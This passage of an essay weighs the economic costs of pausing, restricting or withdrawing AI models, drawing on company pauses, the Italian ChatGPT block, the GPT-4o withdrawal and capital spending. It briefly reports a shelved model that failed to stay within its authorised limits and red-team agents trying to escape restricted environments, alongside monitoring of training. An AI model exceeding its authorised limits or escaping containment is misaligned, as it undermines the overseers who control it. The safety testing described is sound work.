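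During a pause, the chips that would have trained the model can do other work, so the loss is the difference in value between the paused run and whatever replaces it, as with the two postponed bird flu projects. The same applies to staff. If Anthropic's 150 engineers spent three months on security, they did about 38 person-years of work. Anthropic would have paid their salaries anyway, so the loss was the value of the features they would have built, minus the value of the better security.

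Lost time is harder to recover. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks and that extra safety work had taken more time. Astra began reaching customers in September, so the pause affected a product, but only after training had resumed.

For this reason, a company's revenue during a pause is a poor measure of what the pause cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $5 billion a month from its existing models and that this grows by $0.2 billion every month. A new model is due in three months and will add $1 billion a month. If a two-week pause today delays the new model by two weeks, this month's revenue doesn't change. But in the month when the model was due, the company earns $6.1 billion instead of $6.6 billion, so it loses $0.5 billion even though its revenue rose throughout. The loss is larger if every later model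 also arrives two weeks late or if customers move to a competitor, and smaller if the developers make up the lost time.

Anthropic could lose more from its delay than OpenAI did from its pauses, because the delay is longer and affects the start of a new model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research has continued and will make up part of the delay, though far from all of it.

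The safeguards that companies adopt during a pause also have a continuing cost. OpenAI now uses automated systems to check what its most capable models do in training, and it estimates that these checks use about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference they monitor. (Inference is the use of a model to produce answers or actions, rather than the calculations that change the model.) Over a year, the checks would use as much computing as the monitored work does in 73 days. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total. The comparison is rough, since the overhead varies widely between types of work and a training run also includes computing that isn't inference. But it suggests that permanent safeguards could easily use more computing than the pauses left idle.

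### What the pauses bought

Some benefits of AI pauses are easier to observe than those of closing a reactor. OpenAI's September pause, for example, benefited people outside the company. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the Brotli flaw to run their own code on affected systems.

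As a result of its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using for training, and put those environments back into use only after fixing them. The company says it corrected more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses during the November delay. That total doesn't show how much danger was removed, since a weakness can be anything from an outdated setting to an open route to a model's parameters.

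Independent checks cover only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, replying in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

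The companies have reasons to describe these costs as large, to look serious about safety, or as small, to reassure investors. In August, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the pause might put them on different release schedules.

Outsiders could not tell which companies had paused. On 19 August Axios contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had just insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. The table above would omit any competitor that paused without announcing it.

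The companies also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. They could avoid the most expensive interruptions, such as cutting off paying customers, so their pauses are weak evidence of what a government-imposed pause would cost. The pauses do show that a company can stop frontier training for a week or two and restart without obvious lasting damage, but no one knows how the cost would grow over a year.

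### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cost of not releasing a model

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised limits. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a November document, called the decision a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria.

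OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. If this model took the place of GPT-6.1, customers waited an extra two to seven weeks for a new version of Astra, depending on the planned release date in October.

Like Zwentendorf, GPT-6.1 Astra was close to going into use when it was stopped, and OpenAI had already spent the money to train it. But much more of the work was probably reusable than at Zwentendorf, since an AI company can keep training a model it has held back, or reuse its methods and data. Judging by the short interval and the version number, GPT-6.2 seems to have drawn on GPT-6.1, although OpenAI has not published how much it kept.

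An unreleased model can also be useful inside the company or to a few outsiders. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. A company therefore keeps some of the value of a model it doesn't release, while the public can't use it. Withholding a model also avoids only part of the risk, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it.

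More models may be held back in this way. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and employees of both companies told Axios that some models might never reach the public.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Pausing a model in training delays its developer's work, while cutting off a model already in use immediately affects the work of the people who use it. At the end of March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data because of concerns about privacy and children's access. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

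The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared changes in the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, between Italy and other European countries where ChatGPT was still available. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

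On these figures, the programmers lost half of two days' output, or one day's work. The block lasted about 18 working days, so that loss was between 5 and 6 per cent of their output over the whole period.

The recovery came from people getting around the block. Google searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose in Italy, as did the use of Tor, software that hides where a user is. Programmers had lost time mainly while they looked for a way back in. These workarounds limited the disruption, but they also partly defeated the purpose of the block, since people who evaded it were again giving their data to OpenAI.

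Later work cast doubt on the estimate of a 50 per cent drop. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of their code as well as the quantity. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. One possible reason is that beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions from ChatGPT. The later study is the better guide because it has more data and separates the two groups, and it does not support a large loss across both.

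Neither version is a good forecast of the losses from a similar block now. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when Italy blocked it, so few people had rebuilt their work around it. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its own systems. If a company that works like this lost access for a month and couldn't switch to another model, it would lose far more than one day's output.

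### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. Many users complained that they had built their work around GPT-4o or had grown attached to its warmer style of conversation, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI could restore the model easily because it was still running it for software developers, who had kept their access throughout. A partly dismantled nuclear plant cannot be restored this easily. The owner of an AI model can reverse a mistaken withdrawal in days, as long as it has kept the model's parameters and has chips to run the model on.

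Nobody has measured what users lost when GPT-4o was withdrawn. Its replacement, GPT-5, was more capable by most tests, but tests of reasoning and coding don't measure what some people valued in GPT-4o. For them, the loss was a change in something they used every day, which no estimate of productivity includes.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates demand, because most free users had been unable to choose the model since the previous August. But the six-month interval let many subscribers move to newer models at their own pace, much as owners of CFC refrigerators could replace them when they chose.

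### Projects that companies quietly drop

AI projects usually end without a public dispute. S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm, found in a 2025 survey that 42 per cent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. The companies named cost, data privacy and security among the main obstacles.

Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024). The most common cause of failure was that managers misunderstood the problem they wanted AI to solve, or explained it badly. Other causes were poor data, inadequate computing systems, a preference for the newest technology over users' needs, and tasks too hard for AI at the time.

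These abandoned projects are mostly ordinary business failures, and stopping them probably saved money. Companies that drop a project early are in much the same position as Austria's utilities were when they gave up their second nuclear plant, at St. Pantaleon. The high rate of abandonment is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to withdraw an AI system that thousands of people already depend on.

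## Which of these conditions hold for AI?

No change of course that an AI strategy might require meets all eight conditions. If developers slowed down, people would keep the models they already have and most of the hardware could do other work. But a slower pace is hard to define in law, and a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Restricting the release of new models needs little capital and is easy to define, but nobody can take back a model that is already public.

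An AI strategy might call for any of four switches:

- from rapid to slower development of frontier models
- from open to restricted release
- from general systems such as ChatGPT to narrower ones built for one kind of task
- from national competition to limits that several countries accept together

The second switch concerns open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can keep and run a copy. Customers of a restricted model can only send requests to computers that its developer controls.

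| Condition | Slower development | Restricted release | Narrower systems | Joint limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable substitute | Yes, for most current uses | Yes, for most users | For some tasks | Yes, for most current uses |
| Little capital committed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reusable assets and skills | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly, but prices fall if everyone sells at once |
| Few producers, some of whom gain | Few, but each loses by slowing alone | Developers of restricted models gain | Unclear | Few, and leaders may gain if rivals also slow |
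| Schedule known in advance | Possible | Could cause a rush to publish | Possible | Possible, but nobody has agreed one |
| Narrow target with exemptions | Hard to define | Easy to define | Hard to define | Hard to define |
| Procedure for revising the rule | Possible | Works only before publication | Possible | Slow, because every country must agree |
| Agreed rules on losses | None | None | None | None |

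### Older and narrower models as substitutes

If developers slowed down, the substitute for next year's model would be this year's, and existing models already handle most of what people now do with AI. Restricted release also leaves most users with a substitute, because they can send requests to a developer instead of running their own copy. Sending requests to a developer doesn't help those who need to modify a model or keep their data on their own machines. They also lose the assurance that a model will stay available, since no company can withdraw an open-weight model the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

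Moving to narrower systems gives up more, although such systems are already a large business. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, mentions models for biology, robotics, images and sound, and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. But demand in 2026 has grown especially fast for coding and agents, where one general model plans a task, writes the code and operates other software. Separate narrow systems might do many of these steps, but somebody would have to connect them.

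The United States has made this kind of switch before. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. Writing in Verfassungsblog, Maas lists the programme among technologies that governments abandoned. The programme had far fewer users than the hundreds of millions of people who now use general models, so it is weak evidence of what the same switch would cost today.

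Some benefits have no substitute, mainly discoveries that only a more capable model could make. For people who expect many of these, the main drawback of slowing down is the delay in getting them, and idle hardware hardly matters. Maas describes a version of this view among people who care most about the long-term future. They tend to think humanity should develop advanced AI eventually, because a safe version could bring scientific progress and wealth and help prevent other catastrophes.

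Suppose the next generation of AI would add 1 per cent to world output every year. Delaying it by a year would cost a little over $1 trillion, more than the four largest investors plan to spend on equipment in 2026. The delay would break even if it lowered by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that costs a full year of world output. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the benefit or the reduction in risk.

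Developers could make a later switch easier by keeping older models in working order and letting important customers practise with them. The quick return of GPT-4o supports this, but that case mostly involved individual subscribers. Nobody seems to have tested how a company that relies on AI for most of its code would manage with a model a year older.

### How much capital is committed?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and puts the total at up to $828 billion. Most of this spending is for AI.

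The companies can no longer pay for all their capital projects out of their income. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* reports a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which builds data centres for AI customers. In the first nine months of 2026, the five spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion from their operations. They also issued $218 billion in bonds in that period, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

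Their future commitments are much larger than their debts. In July, *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) checked a viral claim against the filings of the same five companies and found about $430 billion of actual debt. The $1.65 trillion consisted of leases that had not yet begun and contracts for purchases and construction. A later Bloomberg count, reported in Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, puts those two categories at $3.2 trillion. That is nearly four and a half years of the companies' operating cash flow at the 2026 rate, though some leases run for up to 30 years and some purchases are unrelated to AI.

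Debt and commitments affect the cost of switching differently. A company must repay its debt whatever it does next, so the borrowed money it has already spent is a sunk cost. It has not yet paid for its commitments, so switching could still save some of that money if the contracts allow the company to cancel them or transfer them to someone else. Few outsiders know what cancellation would cost.

What would happen without a limit on AI is also uncertain, because investors may force a slowdown anyway. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a Bank of America survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI investors to announce a spending cut within six months. But none of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to reduce their AI budget. If the fund managers are right,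 a later limit on AI would cost less than current spending plans suggest.

Companies could lower the cost of a switch by committing in stages, with shorter contracts and the right to cancel. The Waal example supports this under some assumptions, and so does Austria's second nuclear plant, which cost little to drop. But suppliers charge more for flexibility when equipment is scarce. Alphabet's commitments have instead grown almost eightfold in a year.

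### Can data centres do other work?

Buildings and power connections are the easiest parts of a data centre to reuse. Alphabet told investors that about 35 per cent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. The rest went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rating agency KBRA notes in *AI Compute Financings* that a well-located data centre with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades. A long-term power contract also stays useful as long as somebody wants to run computers at that site.

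Chips can also pass quickly from one frontier AI developer to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal doesn't show that the hardware would earn as much outside frontier AI.

How much hardware a limit on training would free up depends on what the limit covers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI spent 9.6 per cent of its research computing budget on the final runs that produce released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

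Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they used exactly half, all of it for research, and devoted the same share of it to final training runs as MiniMax did, those runs would take up about 11 per cent of world capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the rest of the market would take six or seven weeks to add as much capacity as those runs use. A limit on final runs alone would therefore leave little hardware idle.

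A rule that also stopped experiments would free much more computing capacity. Demand is strong enough to absorb some of it, since the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May. But if many developers had to stop at once, they would all be trying to rent out their chips, and prices could fall sharply.

Some owners have more alternative uses for their chips than others. Meta, unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has no public cloud business to rent out its chips through, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. But about half of Meta's chips were running recommender systems in mid-2025, so it has other work for at least some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their hardware, so their options depend on whether they can get out of their contracts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's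 spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Skills are probably easier to reuse than chips. The 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved from product work to security, reliability and privacy did not need new careers. Researchers who specialise in training ever larger models would have more to lose. AI Impacts expects a taboo on research to be harder to establish in AI than in geoengineering because so many people have already built careers in AI.

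Owners can prepare by choosing sites and chips that suit several kinds of work. The best evidence that this helps is Dürnrohr, the Austrian coal plant that took over Zwentendorf's grid connection and most of its staff.

### Few producers, but a close race

People who think AI is easier to limit than it looks often point out that few companies supply and own the hardware. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned $107.6 billion from data centres in its latest quarter, including $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on a German investor website. A government that wanted to monitor large training runs could start with a short list of companies.

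If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a limit on the five leading developers would leave more than half of the hardware uncovered. Controlling where chips go also does not fully control who uses them. American export rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies can still remotely use such chips located in other countries.

Companies that sell access to their own models would gain from a ban on publishing open weights because they would face less competition, much as DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs. That could make a restriction easier to pass, but it is also a reason to check these companies' claims about the danger of open models.

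A company that slows down alone gains no such advantage. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best restricted ones by four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If open-weight developers kept up their pace while the leading company paused for four months, there would be a free equivalent of its best model by the time it resumed.

If the leader slowed down, the followers' pace would depend on how much they learn from it. They can read its publications, study how its models behave, or train their own models on its output. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If followers mostly copy, they would slow down soon after the leader did, and the leader would lose less than the four-month gap implies.

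Denain and Wu tested this idea indirectly. A company that copies needs fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's, and the researchers consider the evidence inconclusive.

Anthropic's policy shows how competition weakens a promise to stop. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It still paused some training later that year, but a promise that depends on such a lead may never apply when the leading companies are only a few months apart.

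In his essays on pacing the frontier, Amodei looks for a way around this through coordination, first among companies and then among governments. Maas gives reasons to doubt that governments will manage it. He finds that AI lacks many of the features that made it possible to ban certain weapons, and describes a common worry that any ban on a fast-moving technology with both civilian and military uses would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

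A company could still promise in advance to slow down if its main rivals do the same, and let outsiders check. DuPont's preference for a treaty that would bind its foreign competitors supports this approach. Some of this checking is already possible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents public estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. With such estimates, outsiders could detect a large expansion more reliably than they could detect a secret training run on existing hardware.

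### Notice and the life of a chip

Notice of a ban on using AI chips would help their owners more if the chips wear out quickly. Under the formula (1 − *N*/*L*)², one year's notice would reduce the owners' loss to 69 per cent of the loss from an immediate ban if the chips last six years, and to 44 per cent if they last three. The formula assumes that the chips' ages are evenly spread, but the largest cloud companies have increased their spending by about 70 per cent a year, so most of their chips are new. With that growth, the figures rise to about 77 and 51 per cent.

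How long AI chips last is disputed. Fortune (2025) reports one critic's estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they overestimate how long their equipment will last. The research firm Alpine Macro replies that better software can make a five-year-old Nvidia chip two to three times as fast as when it was new, and that demand for inference keeps older chips in use. Shorter chip lives would be bad for investors, but they would also give owners more chances to switch technologies without scrapping working equipment.

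These percentages apply only to a total ban on using the chips. A limit on training would cost owners much less, because they could rent the chips out for other work. Developers would most need time to plan and an idea of when the limit will end.

But early notice can do harm. If a government announced that it would restrict open weights in a year, developers could publish everything they had before the deadline. They could also start large training runs early to avoid a coming limit. A restriction on publication would therefore have to take effect as soon as it was announced, though a limit on hardware could be phased in.

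Governments and companies could reduce the problem by stating now which test results or incidents would trigger a slowdown, and what would end it. The CFC timetable and the overrun of the gain-of-function pause both support this. In neither case could producers do irreversible harm by rushing, so this evidence applies better to training AI models than to releasing them openly.

### Can a rule name dangerous training?

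A restriction on open release is simple to define, because publishing a model's weights is a single act that anyone can see. Limits on training are harder to define. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant becomes recognisable early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

A rule could set a threshold for the computing used in a training run. Such thresholds often refer to the final run, but Denain and Wu's figures suggest that most research spending goes elsewhere. Under a limit on final runs, companies could keep experimenting and finish a new model quickly once the limit ended. A limit on all research computing would cover more of the dangerous work, but also a lot of harmless work.

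Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from using it. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, the same kind of computing used to serve customers. An inspector who could see only how busy the chips were might not be able to tell training from use.

A narrow system is just as hard to define. Instagram's recommender systems are large transformers, the same type of model that ChatGPT is based on. A rule based on a system's design or size could therefore stop ordinary products, while one based on its purpose would have to deal with general models sold for a single task.

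The scale of frontier AI is an argument on the other side. AI Impacts expected the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needed large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. So far it does, at least at the leading companies. A government can locate a site as large as Colossus 1, even if it cannot tell from outside what the chips are doing.

The best preparation would be to require developers to report large training runs before any limit exists. Officials could then test a definition against real cases and see how much ordinary computing it would cover. Without that step, a limit could have the same problem as the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research, which stopped tuberculosis projects under an unclear definition. Reporting would have drawbacks, including the risk that commercial secrets leak.

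### Changing the rule when weights are already public

A government can relax a limit on training or allow the release of a restricted model if the danger turns out to be small. But publishing weights is permanent, because people can copy them and run them anywhere. A later ban could stop new releases and remove the weights from large websites, but existing copies would remain, like CFCs already in the atmosphere.

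Because of this, the order of decisions matters more for open release than for any other switch. A developer that starts with restricted access can still publish later, but users wait longer for the open version.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a published model brings its users $2 billion in benefits a year. Testing it for six months before publication has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a danger that would cause $20 billion of net harm. The wait costs $1 billion in delayed benefits and avoids $1 billion of expected harm, so it breaks even. If the tests were better or the potential harm greater, waiting would be worthwhile. But waiting alone achieves much less if another developer will publish a similar model within four months anyway.

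Officials may also keep restrictions in place for too long. AI Impacts observes that regulators get the blame when something they approved goes wrong, but face little criticism for refusing something that would have gone well. NIH's delay in relaxing its recombinant DNA rules fits that pattern.

A fixed waiting period before publication, with a review at the end, would keep the developer from publishing too early and the reviewers from putting off their decision indefinitely. Zwentendorf offers some support for waiting before an irreversible step, since its owners could still sell the unused fuel. The recombinant DNA rules support setting a date for the review. Neither case shows whether tests would find the dangers of an AI model in time.

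### Who would pay investors, workers and users?

There are no agreed rules on who should bear the losses from a change of course in AI. Shareholders would probably notice first. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day in October 2026 after disappointing results. A serious limit on AI could cause a larger fall. But like the write-off of a closed plant, that fall should not count as an additional cost to society, and competitors may gain part of what shareholders lose.

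Debt could spread the losses further. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund warning about companies that borrow to invest in AI equipment that may quickly become obsolete. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a downturn among the technology giants could affect the whole economy and their borrowing may raise the cost of capital for other businesses. A limit that reduced this borrowing might therefore help other companies but hurt lenders.

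Who would bear the losses also depends largely on contracts. Oracle has $664 billion in contracted future revenue and builds data centres for customers such as OpenAI and Meta. If a limit left a customer with capacity it didn't need, the customer would bear the loss as long as it could pay; otherwise, Oracle and its lenders would.

Workers and users have less protection. People who build and equip data centres would lose work if spending fell, while people whose jobs AI might replace could gain time to adapt. Users would lose the benefits of a better model, and no contract entitles them to one that doesn't exist yet. Nobody seems to have estimated the net effect of these gains and losses.

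Governments could settle part of this in advance by announcing a date after which new investments would not qualify for compensation if the rules change. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used the 2011 moratorium as a similar cutoff. The Multilateral Fund, which has a formula for the extra cost of a switch, is a better model for poorer countries that join a common limit. In AI, the loss would mostly be delayed benefits, which are much harder to put into a formula than the price of factory equipment.

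### Do the historical cases apply to AI at all?

Maas found in 2022 that several features that had helped with past restraint were absent or weaker in AI. One was the lack of profitable uses before the technology was fully developed. That difference has since grown. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so developers no longer have to reach advanced AI before they make money.

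Growth in AI spending has also weakened one of AI Impacts' more hopeful comparisons. AI Impacts concluded from its case studies that societies can hold back even very valuable technologies. When it summarised those studies, annual funding for AI was around $100 billion, far below the trillions it thought geoengineering might be worth. Four companies now plan to spend more than seven times that funding in a year. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which gives them a stronger reason to resist limits.

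The historical record is also open to doubt, because some of the cases Maas lists may not be examples of restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, for example, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Maas acknowledges that it is often hard to tell why people abandoned a technology. If many of them did so because it didn't work well, their decisions are weak evidence of what would be lost by giving up one that does.

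Maas still thinks the record is less discouraging than people assume, because failed attempts at arms control are easier to remember than weapons that nobody built. He suggests that governments could influence the course of AI by redirecting investment in hardware. Early neural networks, the forerunners of today's models, may have fallen decades behind because money and hardware went to another approach. Redirecting investment would be much harder now that so much money is committed to chips for current models, but it could still affect what companies buy when those chips wear out. He concludes that history provides no blueprint for restraint in AI, but that restraint is worth keeping as a backup.

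AI Impacts raises the problem that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. The danger from most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants were about twice as risky as one. This difference would affect the benefit of a switch more than its cost, because a limit that stopped nine AI developers out of ten could cost nearly as much as one that stopped them all but would leave much of the danger in place.
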